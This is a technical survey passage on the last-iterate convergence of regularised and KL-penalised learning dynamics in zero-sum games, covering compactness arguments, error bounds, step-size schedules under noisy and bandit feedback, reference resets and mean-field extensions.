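Several papers use compactness to prove convergence for moving references, without using the distance to each equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses this argument. Let D be the smallest KL divergence between the reference and the equilibrium set, and let D_k be its value in round k. D_k decreases, so it has a limit b. If b were positive, all the references would stay in the compact set Ω where D lies between b and D₀. The change in D over one round is a continuous function of the reference, so it has a maximum δ on Ω. If δ is negative, D would fall below zero after more than D₀/(−δ) rounds, which is impossible, so b must be zero.

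The paper calls Ω compact because it is closed and bounded, but Ω is defined inside the open simplex. A set can be closed relative to the open simplex and still lack limit points on the simplex's boundary. In the game with the safe action, D tends to 0.020 along a sequence of fully mixed policies approaching the pair in which the row player always plays safe and the column player plays uniformly. If b is below 0.020, this limit belongs to the closure of Ω but not to Ω, so Ω is not compact.

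Abe and colleagues instead define Ω in the full, closed policy space. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same argument for aligning language models. The closed space makes Ω compact, provided D can take the value infinity, but it also adds boundary references at which D may not decrease. If the row player's reference always plays safe, the penalty excludes its other two actions. The column player then earns the same from both actions, so it stays at its uniform reference. Neither reference changes in that round, although the row player could gain 0.3 by switching to its first action. So δ is zero, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

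The Fejér inequality fixes the proof for this game. If z* is a fully mixed equilibrium, KL(z*‖r) never rises above its initial value, so no probability in r can become very small. From a uniform start, every row probability stays above 0.014. The references therefore remain in a compact set in the interior of the simplex, where D strictly decreases except at equilibria.

For zero-sum matrix games without a fully mixed equilibrium, a longer argument works.

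1. Every such game has an equilibrium z* at which all unused actions earn strictly less than the used ones. Summing the identity for z* over all rounds shows that the probabilities placed on these unused actions have a finite total.
2. Let r̄ be any limit point of the references. Because KL(z*‖r) stays bounded, r̄ uses exactly the same actions as z*. The steps KL(r⁺‖r) tend to zero, so all these actions earn the same at r̄.
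3. Applying the identity to r̄ in place of z* shows that KL(r̄‖r) can rise in a round only by a multiple of the probability on the unused actions. These rises have a finite sum, so the references are quasi-Fejér monotone with respect to r̄ and converge to it.
4. The average of the references has the same limit. Its exploitability tends to zero by the usual regret argument, so r̄ is a Nash equilibrium.

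### Error bounds

The compactness lemma gives no rate. For that, one needs an error bound, an inequality of the form

distance(z, E) ≤ C · g(z)^β

for some constants C and β > 0. In the game with the safe action we can compute one exactly. Measure distance by the sum of absolute changes in both players' probabilities. The column player is 2|d| away from its equilibrium policy. The row player can reach its set by moving a probability of |e|/5 between its first two actions, and no shorter move is enough. The distance is therefore 2|d| + 2|e|/5. Comparing this with the formula for exploitability gives

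distance ≤ exploitability ≤ 1.5 × distance.

Every zero-sum matrix game has a bound with β = 1, because its equilibria are the solutions of a finite system of linear inequalities. Hoffman's theorem bounds the distance to the solution set of such a system by a constant times the largest violation of any inequality. The constant depends on the game and can be very large. For example, if one player chooses between payoffs κ and 0, the gap is κ times the probability of the worse action and the distance is twice that probability, so the constant is 2/κ, which grows without bound as κ tends to zero.

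Penalised games have an error bound with β = 1/2. *Beyond Pessimism* shows that a player who deviates from its regularised best response loses exactly α times the KL divergence from its policy to that best response. Let each player in turn deviate while the other plays its equilibrium policy. The total loss is at most the penalised gap, so

penalised gap ≥ α KL(z‖z*) ≥ (α/2)‖z − z*‖².

The distance is therefore at most √(2 × gap/α). This bound uses KL(z‖z*), while the contraction proof for MMD uses KL(z*‖z).

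The exponent β can be much smaller when the payoffs are flat near the equilibrium. For example, if a single player minimises x⁴ and the gap is the squared gradient, 16x⁶, then β is only 1/6. When the gap is one millionth, the distance to the equilibrium is still 0.063. Lin and colleagues state their rate for the squared gradient, so converting it to a rate for distance requires an error bound.

An error bound can turn a descent inequality into a linear rate. For the moving references, suppose every probability stays above p. The exact formula for exploitability in the penalised game then shows that the exploitability of r⁺ is at most (2α/p)√KL(r⁺‖r). The error bound makes the distance at most C times this exploitability, and D(r⁺) is at most the squared distance divided by p. Since D falls by at least KL(r⁺‖r), combining the three bounds gives

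D(r⁺) ≤ M[D(r) − D(r⁺)], with M = 4α²C²/p³.

Each round therefore multiplies D by at most M/(1 + M). With α = C = 1 and p = 0.014, M is above one million, so the proof guarantees a reduction of less than one millionth of D per round, whereas in the table D roughly halves each round. The proof establishes a linear rate, but its constant is useless for predicting how fast D shrinks.

A rate for distance requires some condition of this kind. Pischke notes that, without one, many common iterations have no computable rate of convergence in general, even when all their parameters are computable. One can still obtain a rate of metastability, which bounds how long one must wait for a stretch of any prescribed length in which the iterates stay close together.

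A rate for exploitability does not depend on the game in this way. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) studies a variant of multiplicative weights in matrix games of size n. It proves that the KL divergence from equilibrium keeps shrinking until the policies form a (4 ln n + 6)η-approximate equilibrium. Choosing η to match a target ε gives an ε-approximate equilibrium after order (1/ε²) log(1/ε) steps, with a constant that depends on n but not on the payoffs. Converting this result into a bound on distance still requires multiplying ε by the game's constant C.

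## Setting step sizes when payoffs are estimated from samples

The linear rates above apply when players see their exact expected payoffs. Players who estimate payoffs from sampled play make an error at every step, and the step size determines how much of that error stays in the policy.

Let aₜ be the expected KL distance from the regularised equilibrium z* to the current policy. From here on, η is the step size of mirror descent on the penalised payoffs, written s in the comparison with PU and OMWU. If the estimates are correct on average, their errors cancel to first order, because the players fix their policies before they draw the samples. A term of order η² remains:

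aₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηα)aₜ + Cη².

In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues prove this inequality for players who see only the payoff of the action they played. If the players have n and m actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, C is (n + m)/2. Each player first moves its policy towards the reference, then samples an action from the new policy and takes a mirror descent step with the estimated payoffs. The inequality holds for any η up to 1/α.

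Adding 1 to the payoffs of the running game and dividing by 3 puts them between 0 and 1. The penalty weight α is also divided by 3, so it falls from 1 to 1/3, and C = 2.

### The error floor under a constant step

Applying the inequality repeatedly with a constant step gives

aₜ ≤ (1 − ηα)ᵗ a₀ + Cη/α.

The first term vanishes as t grows, but the second is a floor that does not depend on t. In the running game this floor is 6η. A uniform start is 0.024 from the equilibrium, so for any step size above 0.004 the floor exceeds the starting distance. The bound is loose here. Linearising the update near z* gives a floor of about 0.23η/α, which is nearly nine times lower but still proportional to η.

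The noise persists because sampled payoffs keep varying even at the equilibrium. In Lin and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent, if the noise has a fixed variance, a constant step leaves the players' actions spread over the whole action set, so they cannot converge. A constant step is enough for convergence in cocoercive games if the variance shrinks in proportion to the squared payoff gradient. Sampling actions from mixed policies produces noise with a fixed variance.

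### Steps that shrink like 1/t

Take ηₜ = 2/(α(t + 2)) for t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Then 1 − ηₜα = t/(t + 2), and multiplying the recursion by (t + 1)(t + 2) gives

(t + 1)(t + 2)aₜ₊₁ ≤ t(t + 1)aₜ + 4C/α².

Summing over the first T steps leaves T(T + 1)a_T ≤ 4CT/α², so

a_T ≤ 4C/(α²(T + 1)).

The bound does not depend on the starting distance because the first step, of size 1/α, erases the starting policy. In the running game the bound is 72/(T + 1). The table compares the guaranteed distances for a starting distance of 0.0242.

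| Steps | Constant η = 0.001 | Constant η = 0.0001 | Decreasing η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0190 | 0.0234 | 0.0719 |
| 10,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0175 | 0.0072 |
| 100,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0006 | 0.00007 |

With the decreasing schedule, the bound on the distance to equilibrium shrinks toward zero, but the large first steps lose the benefit of starting close to equilibrium. Starting the schedule at t = 2,975, where 72/(t + 1) equals the starting distance, keeps the bound at or below 0.0242.

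With steps c/(αt), the recursion gives a rate of 1/t for c > 1 but only t^(−c) for c < 1, so the factor 2 in the schedule leaves a margin. In a general strongly monotone game, one has to estimate the monotonicity constant to ensure that c > 1, whereas with a KL penalty in a monotone game, the user knows α because they choose it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, fit a payoff model to a fixed set of recorded games. The players then learn inside the model, using the same schedule with exact payoffs, and the KL distance falls like 1/T. More self-play cannot correct errors in the model, so the final bound has a separate term for them, which shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of recorded games.

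### The classical conditions and the Robbins–Siegmund lemma

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the standard conditions on decreasing step sizes in 1951. The steps must sum to infinity, and the sum of their squares must be finite.

Step sizes with an infinite sum keep learning from stopping before it converges. The recursion multiplies the starting distance by the product of the factors 1 − ηₜα, which has a positive limit if the step sizes have a finite sum. For example, if ηₜ = 1/(α(t + 1)²) for t ≥ 1, the product tends to 1/2, so the bound never falls below half the starting distance, even without noise.

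A finite sum of squares limits the total noise. The recursion can do without it when only the expected distance matters: if the steps tend to zero and have an infinite sum, aₜ follows the falling floor Cηₜ/α down to zero. The condition is useful for showing that each single run converges, and for games without a contraction. Proofs of both kinds often use the Robbins–Siegmund lemma. Suppose Vₜ ≥ 0 is a random distance with

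E[Vₜ₊₁ given the past] ≤ (1 + cₜ)Vₜ − Uₜ + εₜ,

where Uₜ, cₜ and εₜ are non-negative and the cₜ and εₜ have finite sums. Then, with probability one, Vₜ converges and the Uₜ have a finite sum.

The proof is short when cₜ = 0 and the εₜ are fixed numbers. The sum of Vₜ, all past values of U, and all present and future values of ε is non-negative, and its expected next value never exceeds its current value. It is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, so it converges with probability one. The sum of the remaining ε terms tends to zero, and the sum of the U terms converges because it never decreases and stays bounded, so Vₜ converges too.

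For the penalised game, let Vₜ be the KL distance from z*, and set Uₜ = ηₜαVₜ and εₜ = Cηₜ². The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so by the lemma Vₜ converges and Σₜ ηₜVₜ is finite. Since Σₜ ηₜ is infinite, Σₜ ηₜVₜ would also be infinite if Vₜ had a positive limit, so the limit is zero.

Without a penalty, Uₜ is zero, so nothing pulls the policies towards the equilibrium, and the lemma shows only that their distance from it settles at some value. Suppose players in the running game start close to the equilibrium and use multiplicative weights with exact payoffs and ηₜ = 0.5/t, which satisfies both step conditions. Their KL distance grows by about 70% and then levels off, while the policies keep circling more and more slowly.

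The Fejér argument requires the distances to all equilibria to converge in the same run. For each equilibrium, the lemma guarantees convergence except on an event of probability zero, but this event can differ between equilibria. If a game has uncountably many equilibria, the union of these events can have positive probability. Proofs therefore apply the lemma to a countable dense set of equilibria and extend the result to the rest by continuity.

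Etesami (2022), in *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains*, proves convergence with probability one for players who see only their realised payoffs, but for an averaged gap rather than the last policy.

### The differential-equation method

When no inequality shrinks a distance at every step, one can compare the noisy updates with a differential equation. Write the update as

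zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + ηₜ[h(zₜ) + noise],

and place zₜ at the time η₀ + … + ηₜ₋₁. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out over any fixed stretch of time, and the path follows solutions of dz/dt = h(z) more and more closely. The infinite sum of steps makes this clock run forever, and the finite sum of squares makes the accumulated noise settle. Suppose that a continuous function falls along every solution outside the equilibrium set and is constant on that set. Then the policies approach the set with probability one.

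In the penalised running game, let u and v be the players' log-odds. With uniform references the equation is

du/dt = 5y₁ − 2 − αu and dv/dt = 2 − 5x₁ − αv.

When α > 0, the KL distance from z* falls along solutions of the continuous-time dynamics at the rate α[KL(z‖z*) + KL(z*‖z)], so the method proves convergence. At α = 0, the solutions are closed loops, and the method cannot rule out that the iterates keep cycling.

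The policies must also stay in a bounded region where h is Lipschitz, which needs a separate proof. Probabilities are bounded, but the penalty's gradient is infinite at the edge of the simplex. Writing the policies as log-odds avoids that problem, and the earlier bound of R/α on log-ratios keeps the log-odds bounded if no estimated payoff difference exceeds R. Estimates that divide by small probabilities can produce differences larger than any fixed R. Even when the method applies, it gives no convergence rate.

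### Seeing only the payoff of the action played

With payoff-only (bandit) feedback, a player observes only the payoff of the action it played. It usually estimates the losses of all its actions by importance weighting. The player converts its payoff into a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, then estimates the loss of the action a it played as ℓ/π(a) and the loss of every other action as zero. Dividing by π(a), the probability of choosing a, makes the estimates correct on average.

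However, its variance grows near the boundary of the simplex. If the column player plays its equilibrium policy in the rescaled running game, the row player's estimate for its first action has a mean square of 1.5 when x₁ = 2/5 and 60 when x₁ = 0.01.

The damage depends on the divergence that measures the step, because each divergence gives the squared estimate a different weight.

| Divergence | Weighted square of one estimate | Value at ℓ = 1, π(a) = 0.01 | Largest average over the sampled action |
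|---|---|---|---|
| Half squared Euclidean distance | ℓ²/π(a)² | 10,000 | Unbounded |
| KL | ℓ²/π(a) | 100 | n |
| Log-barrier | ℓ² | 1 | 1 |

KL cancels one of the two factors of 1/π(a), which is enough to bound the average and explains why C is (n + m)/2. A single unlucky draw can still move the policy far, so bounds that hold with high probability need further safeguards. Using losses instead of gains also helps, because an estimated loss can only lower the weight of the action just played. An estimated gain divided by a tiny probability could make a rare action almost certain in one step.

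### Scheduling the penalty and the step together

A large penalty makes learning fast but leaves a bias of order α in the exploitability. With the decreasing schedule, the KL distance after T rounds is of order 1/(α²T), which adds a term of order 1/(α√T). The two are equal when α is about T^(−1/4). With this choice, Fiegel and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square exploitability after T rounds is at most

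3√2 · ((n + m)/T)^(1/4) · √log(nm).

This is about 21/T^(1/4) in the original payoffs of the running game, so guaranteeing 0.1 takes two billion rounds. With exact payoffs, MMD needed 28,000 steps. The players must also know T in advance to set α, and at an earlier round t the guarantee is only of order T^(1/4)/√t.

Lowering the penalty during learning removes the need to know T but means the target changes over time. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave the first finite rate for players who observe only their own payoffs. Its algorithm uses the step size ηₜ = t^(−5/8) and the penalty weight αₜ = t^(−1/8), and adds βₜ = t^(−3/8) to the probability in the denominator of each estimate. This clipping limits the variance but biases the estimates. The algorithm also keeps every probability above 1/(nt²).

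The recursion now tracks the distance to the current regularised equilibrium. It has extra terms for the clipping and for the equilibrium's movement, which is of order 1/t up to logarithms. Dividing each error by the contraction ηₜαₜ = t^(−3/4) shows how much it contributes to the KL distance:

- the noise, of order ηₜ², contributes t^(−1/2);
- the clipping bias, of order ηₜβₜ, contributes t^(−1/4);
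- the moving equilibrium contributes t^(−1/4).

The KL distance is therefore of order t^(−1/4). Its square root, t^(−1/8), matches the bias from the penalty. Cai and colleagues prove that exploitability falls at this rate for all rounds with high probability, and at a rate of t^(−1/6) in expectation. Balancing only the noise against the target's movement also gives t^(−1/6), with αₜ = t^(−1/6) and ηₜ = t^(−1/2). The moving target slows the guarantee from T^(−1/4) to t^(−1/6).

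### Why independent learners cannot beat t^(−1/4)

The lower bound in *The Harder Path* comes from games in which one player's good play hides information from the other. The row player loses either 0 or 1 at random, and the probabilities of losing 1 are

[[2/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε], [1/3, 2/3]].

For every small ε, the column player's only equilibrium policy is (1/2, 1/2), but the row player's equilibrium policy depends on ε. If the column player plays its first action with probability 1/2 + d, the row player's first action loses with probability 1/2 + d/3 − 2dε. At d = 0 this probability is 1/2 for every ε, so the row player can learn nothing about the unknown ε.

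Each round provides information of order d²ε². If exploitability falls like t^(−1/4), d² falls at least as fast as t^(−1/2), and the total information after T rounds is at most of order ε²√T. The row player therefore cannot detect the sign of an ε much smaller than T^(−1/4), and a wrong guess results in exploitability of order ε. Fiegel and colleagues obtain T^(−1/3) for expected instead of root-mean-square exploitability.

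The lower bound depends on the losses being random. It does not cover the running game with fixed payoffs, where a row player who plays its first action receives either 2 or −1, which reveals the column player's action.

### Reaching the limit at every round

*The Harder Path* also gives two methods that match the lower bound at every round, up to logarithmic factors. In the first, the players randomly switch between exploring with a standard low-regret method and playing that method's average policy. For expected exploitability, they explore with probability t^(−1/3), which gives about t^(2/3) exploration rounds, enough to make the average accurate to order t^(−1/3). In the second, the players restart the KL-penalised method with increasingly long horizons and play the old run's policy while the new run catches up. Both methods require the players to switch in the same rounds, using a shared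 random seed.

The algorithm in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) needs neither a shared seed nor a known horizon. It replaces the KL penalty with the log-barrier, −Σ log π(a), and measures each step with the divergence that the log-barrier generates. For a uniform reference ρ over n actions, the log-barrier equals n·KL(ρ‖π) plus a constant, so it is the reversed KL penalty described earlier.

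Up to constants and a delayed start, the step is t^(−3/4) and the penalty weight is t^(−1/4) times a logarithm. Instead of the distance to a moving equilibrium, the proof tracks the length of the penalised payoff gradient, after removing the directions that leave the simplex. Lowering the penalty changes this gradient only slightly, however far the equilibrium moves. After rescaling, the squared length Uₜ satisfies

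Uₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/t)Uₜ + bₜ₊₁ + Wₜ₊₁,

where bₜ₊₁ is at most of order t^(−3/2) and the noise Wₜ₊₁ averages to zero. The squared length therefore falls like t^(−1/2), and the length like t^(−1/4). Once the length is below αₜ, exploitability is at most 2Kαₜ, where K is the players' total number of actions.

The proof bounds Uₜ in all rounds at once by showing that exp(√t·Uₜ − log t) is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, Uₜ stays below log(t/δ)/√t in every round. Fiegel and colleagues do not compute the constants, which they expect to be large in theory, and they leave open whether other penalties could also adapt to an unknown horizon. Their theorem does not cover the usual penalty KL(π‖ρ).

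*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches the same exponent for more general policy sets. However, its players see the expected loss of their mixed policies, as Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) extends the t^(−1/4) rate to games with many states, provided the expected time to reach any state from any other is bounded.

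Players who see their opponent's action can estimate the payoff matrix itself, which changes the limit on how fast they can converge. Hait and colleagues prove a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability, using an algorithm that changes its policies only about log t times in t rounds. At each change, it solves an estimated game with a log-barrier penalty. Mixing the best current estimate with uniform play guarantees only t^(−1/4). The problem is hard because measuring the exploitability of one pair of policies requires sampling other pairs, which may be bad. The faster rate applies to preference learning, where one program chooses both responses being compared.

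### Making the average policy the last one

A different approach, from Cai and colleagues' *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, doesn't track any distance. At step t, each player plays the running average of the strategies produced by a low-regret method.

1. Take the policy xₜ from the inner method, without playing it.
2. Play the average of x₁, …, xₜ and observe the payoff vector ūₜ, which gives the payoff of every action.
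3. Compute uₜ = t·ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁) and pass it to the inner method.

Because all players play averages and payoffs are linear in the opponents' policies, ūₜ is the average of the payoff vectors against the opponents' inner policies. The subtraction therefore recovers the payoff vector for step t exactly. By induction, the inner methods behave as if they were playing each other directly, so each player's policy in use always equals the average of its inner policies.

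Suppose the column player's first two inner policies in the running game have y₁ = 0.500 and 0.438. In the second round it plays their average, 0.469, and the row player sees a payoff difference of 0.344 between its actions. Doubling this and subtracting the first round's difference, 0.5, gives 0.188, which is the difference against the unplayed policy 0.438, up to rounding.

The construction requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own policy and in the joint policy of its opponents. All two-player matrix games qualify, as do polymatrix games, in which each player plays a matrix game with each neighbour in a network. General three-player games do not, because their payoffs contain products of two opponents' probabilities. Even in games that qualify, the last policy reaches a Nash equilibrium only if the inner average does. The regret argument guarantees that the inner average does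 when all players' payoffs sum to zero.

With OMWU as the inner method and no penalty, the last policy's exploitability falls as 1/T, and the constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. In the running game, about 170 steps guarantee an exploitability of 0.1.

Sampling noise weakens the result because recovering uₜ multiplies the estimation error by t. For payoff-only feedback, Cai and colleagues therefore hold the t-th average policy for about t⁴ rounds and mix in a fraction 1/t of uniform play. Each action then gets at least about t³ samples, so the error is of order t^(−3/2) in its estimated payoff and t^(−1/2) in its recovered payoff. Their regret bound depends on the sum of the squared errors in the recovered payoffs, which grows only like log t. Exploitability after t policies is then of order 1/t, up to logarithms. Since t policies take about t⁵ rounds, the rate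 after k rounds is k^(−1/5), which is faster than the 2023 rate of k^(−1/8) but slower than the log-barrier's k^(−1/4).

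## Reaching an exact equilibrium by shrinking the penalty or moving the reference

A penalty of fixed weight α leaves the players at a regularised equilibrium, whose exploitability is of order α. To remove this bias, the players can either lower α during learning and keep the reference fixed, or keep α fixed and move the reference towards an equilibrium, where the penalty no longer biases the solution. Below, η is again the MMD step size.

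### How slowly the penalty must fall

Lowering α weakens the pull towards the regularised equilibrium and also lowers the largest safe step. Near the equilibrium of the running game, for small α, one MMD step multiplies the KL distance by about

1 + 1.44η² − 2αη.

The pull of the penalty outweighs the outward drift only if the step size η is below about 1.4α, so if η stays constant while α shrinks to zero, the policies must eventually spiral outwards. With η = 0.1 and αₜ = 1/(5√t), this starts at the eighth step.

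If η shrinks in proportion to α, the penalty can still fall too fast. With αₜ = t^(−3/4) and ηₜ = αₜ/4, the products ηₜαₜ have a finite sum, so the penalty's pull removes only about 40% of an initial error over an infinite run. The players keep circling at a positive distance from the equilibrium.

The target also moves whenever α changes, and the players have to catch up with it. Cai and colleagues' 2023 analysis, described earlier, bounds this movement by order 1/t per step, up to logarithms. For schedules αₜ = t^(−a) and ηₜ = t^(−b), the conditions are therefore:

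- b ≥ a, so that the pull beats the drift (b > a if the payoffs are noisy, and a small enough constant in front of η if b = a);
- a + b < 1, so that the pull ηₜαₜ outweighs the movement of the target.

Cai and colleagues' schedule has a = 1/8 and b = 5/8. The log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues has a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, exactly at the boundary of the second condition. The method can work there because its proof does not track the distance to a moving target.

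Older work in optimisation calls this approach iterative Tikhonov regularisation. According to Abe and colleagues, its convergence theorems mostly give no rate, and they impose joint conditions on the two sequences that make it hard to choose a good step size.

With exact payoffs, α and η can fall together, so a can be anything below 1/2. In the running game, αₜ = ηₜ = t^(−0.4) makes exploitability fall like t^(−0.4). With αₜ = ηₜ = 1/√t, the penalty falls faster but exploitability falls only like t^(−0.28), because each step multiplies the KL distance by about 1 − 0.56/t. A prediction step, as in the PU method of Cen, Wei and Chi, allows a larger a because its step size need not shrink with α. The penalty can then fall almost like 1/t.

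### Which equilibrium a shrinking penalty selects

In a monotone game, the regularised equilibria approach the Nash equilibrium closest to the reference. Let z_α be the regularised equilibrium for weight α, and let z* be any Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium condition for z_α and monotonicity together give

⟨log(z_α/ρ), z* − z_α⟩ ≥ 0,

and the three-point identity turns this into

KL(z*‖ρ) ≥ KL(z_α‖ρ) + KL(z*‖z_α).

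So z_α is at least as close to the reference as every Nash equilibrium is. By the bias bound, every limit of z_α as α tends to zero is a Nash equilibrium, and by this inequality it minimises KL(z*‖ρ) over all Nash equilibria z*. The minimiser is unique because the equilibrium set is convex and KL is strictly convex in its first argument.

With a uniform reference, shrinking the penalty selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy. In the game with the safe action, the row player's policy tends to (0.265, 0.397, 0.338), and the moving references ended up at the same policy. The two methods may select different equilibria in other games.

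### Resetting the reference

Suppose the players solve the penalised game exactly for the reference r and take the solution r⁺ as their next reference. This is the proximal-point method with KL as the distance. By the identity derived earlier for moving references, every reset in a monotone game brings the reference closer to every Nash equilibrium z*:

KL(z*‖r⁺) ≤ KL(z*‖r) − KL(r⁺‖r).

Unlike the one-step contraction for MMD, this inequality has no error term and sets no limit on α.

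If the references converge from a fully mixed start, their limit is an exact equilibrium. Since r⁺ is proportional to r · exp(q/α), where q is the vector of payoffs at r⁺, each reset multiplies the ratio of two actions' probabilities by exp(payoff difference/α). Two actions that keep positive probability in the limit must earn the same payoff at the limit, because otherwise their ratio would keep changing. An action whose probability tends to zero cannot earn more than the others, because its probability would grow at every late reset if it did. So no player can gain by switching actions. This argument does not require monotonicity or zero-sum payoffs.

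The Fejér argument proves that the references converge in any monotone game with a fully mixed equilibrium, and the longer argument given with it proves that they converge in every zero-sum matrix game. Abe and colleagues state that the references converge to a single Nash equilibrium in all monotone games, for any Bregman penalty with a strongly convex generator, but their proof has the gap at the boundary described earlier. They also state that the references converge to the equilibrium set for some other penalties, including the reversed KL(ρ‖p).

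In the running game, a reset changes the log-odds by

new row log-odds = old row log-odds + (5y₁⁺ − 2)/α,

new column log-odds = old column log-odds + (2 − 5x₁⁺)/α.

This is multiplicative weights with step size 1/α, except that the payoffs come from the next policies instead of the current ones. With α = 1 and a uniform start, the first reset gives (0.489, 0.391), with log-odds −0.045 and −0.443. The second gives (0.432, 0.354). Substituting these values confirms the result, since −0.045 + (5 × 0.354 − 2) = −0.275, the log-odds of 0.432, and −0.443 + (2 − 5 × 0.432) = −0.60, the log-odds of 0.354.

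| Resets | x₁ | y₁ | KL distance from Nash | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0403 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.0160 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.0066 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.0027 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.0011 | 0.083 |

With a fixed reference, the iterates would never have moved past the second row. Near the equilibrium, each reset multiplies the KL distance by 1/(1 + 1.44/α²), which is 0.41 at α = 1 and 0.007 at α = 0.1. Reaching a distance of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes 12 resets at α = 1 but only 3 at α = 0.1. However, solving each penalised game to a given accuracy takes about 90 times as many MMD steps at α = 0.1, based on the guaranteed factors of 0.9975 at α = 0.1 and 0.80 at α = 1. A moderate α therefore takes fewer MMD steps overall, whereas the bias bound for a fixed reference suggests using a small α.

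### Regularised Nash dynamics

Regularised Nash dynamics is this scheme with the penalty in the rewards and a learning rule that runs until it settles before each reset. Pérolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) supplied the theory in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. They showed that unpenalised learning keeps returning close to its starting point in sequential games, as was already known for matrix games. They also showed that several changes to the rewards make learning converge to a slightly modified equilibrium, and that one can recover the original equilibrium when it is in the interior.

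In a zero-sum matrix game, the continuous-time argument from the running game shows that the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt) during the settling stage. The interior condition keeps the references away from the boundary of the simplex, as in the Fejér argument. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, combines the scheme with neural networks.

### The cost of stopping each round early

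No finite number of MMD steps solves the penalised game exactly. If a round stops at a policy whose log-probabilities are within e of those of r⁺, then in a two-player game the distance to each equilibrium is at most 2e larger than after an exact reset. If these errors have a finite sum over all rounds, the references are quasi-Fejér monotone, and they still converge to one Nash equilibrium in a monotone matrix game with a fully mixed equilibrium.

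When payoffs are exact, short rounds are enough to keep the sum of the errors finite. By the MMD theorem, the payoff errors shrink geometrically within a round, and the errors in log-probabilities shrink with them. The constants are the same in every round because the log-ratios to the reference never exceed R/α. If the length of round k is proportional to log k, with a large enough constant, the errors fall below 1/k², which has a finite sum. The policies in use during a round also converge, since their distance from r⁺ is at most KL(r⁺‖r), which tends to zero.

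A rate for the last reference also requires that the moves never grow. With Euclidean distance and no constraints, an exact reset is z⁺ = z − F(z⁺)/α. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (2020) proves that the gradient's norm is then no larger at z⁺ than at z, so each move is no longer than the one before. Since the squared moves have a finite sum, the K-th move is at most of order 1/√K. The proof relies on the squared distance, and the same calculation with KL does not compare one move with the next.

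Adaptively perturbed mirror descent, the method of Abe and colleagues, resets the reference to the current policy after a fixed number of steps. Their rates apply when both the penalty and the step use squared Euclidean distance. In their proof, the exploitability after a reset is at most a constant times the length of the last move, plus a constant times the error of the last inner solution. If each inner solution has error e, the squared length of the last move is at most of order

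1/K + K·e.

The inner errors do not worsen the rate as long as e is below about 1/K². With exact payoffs, e shrinks geometrically, so intervals of order ln T are long enough. With noise of fixed variance, an interval of length m gives an error of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, so m must be about K⁴. The total number of steps T is then about K⁵, which allows only about T^(1/5) resets and gives a rate of 1/√K, or about T^(−1/10).

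Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, improved both rates by changing only the point the penalty pulls towards. In round k, this point is (k·σₖ + σ₁)/(k + 1), a mixture of the latest reference σₖ and the first one σ₁, with the weight on σ₁ fading as k grows. The reference's last move then shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K, but each inner error must be below about 1/K³. With noise, this requires intervals of length K⁶ and T = K⁷.

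| Method | Payoffs | Steps between resets | Exploitability after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed mirror descent (2024) | Exact | ln T | ln T/√T |
| Perturbed mirror descent (2024) | Noisy | T^(4/5) | ln T/T^(1/10) |
| Boosted gradient ascent (2025) | Exact | ln T | ln T/T |
| Boosted gradient ascent (2025) | Noisy | T^(6/7) | ln T/T^(1/7) |

The intervals and rates omit constants. The first rate is slightly loose, because 1/√K is of order √(ln T/T) when K is of order T/ln T. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error with noisy payoffs takes 1,024 times as many steps under the 2024 rate and 128 times as many under the 2025 rate. Both noisy results assume the noise has bounded variance. The variance of importance-weighted estimates from payoff-only feedback grows without bound near the edge of the simplex, so these theorems do not cover them.

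In experiments, the 2024 method did much better than its convergence rate under noise suggests. Abe and colleagues tested it on three-player games in which each pair of players plays a zero-sum matrix game, with up to 50 actions per player. Its exploitability, averaged over 100 runs, was lower than that of plain and optimistic multiplicative weights, both with and without noise. With exact payoffs, the Euclidean version converged faster than the KL version.

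### Very large populations

A mean-field game models a very large population of identical players by one representative player and the distribution of everyone's states. Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024) apply KL resets to these games in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*. They assume monotonicity, which roughly means that a state becomes less rewarding as more players occupy it. They state that with exact resets, the distance to the set of equilibria goes to zero.

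The proof for ordinary games does not carry over directly because a KL divergence between policies now has to weight the states, and the proof would need two different weightings. The distance to equilibrium weights states by the equilibrium population, while the length of a move weights them by the current population. Isobe and colleagues therefore drop the term for the length of the move. They instead claim that a policy's payoff loss against the equilibrium population is at least C · distance^β, where C and β are positive constants and distance is measured to the equilibrium set.

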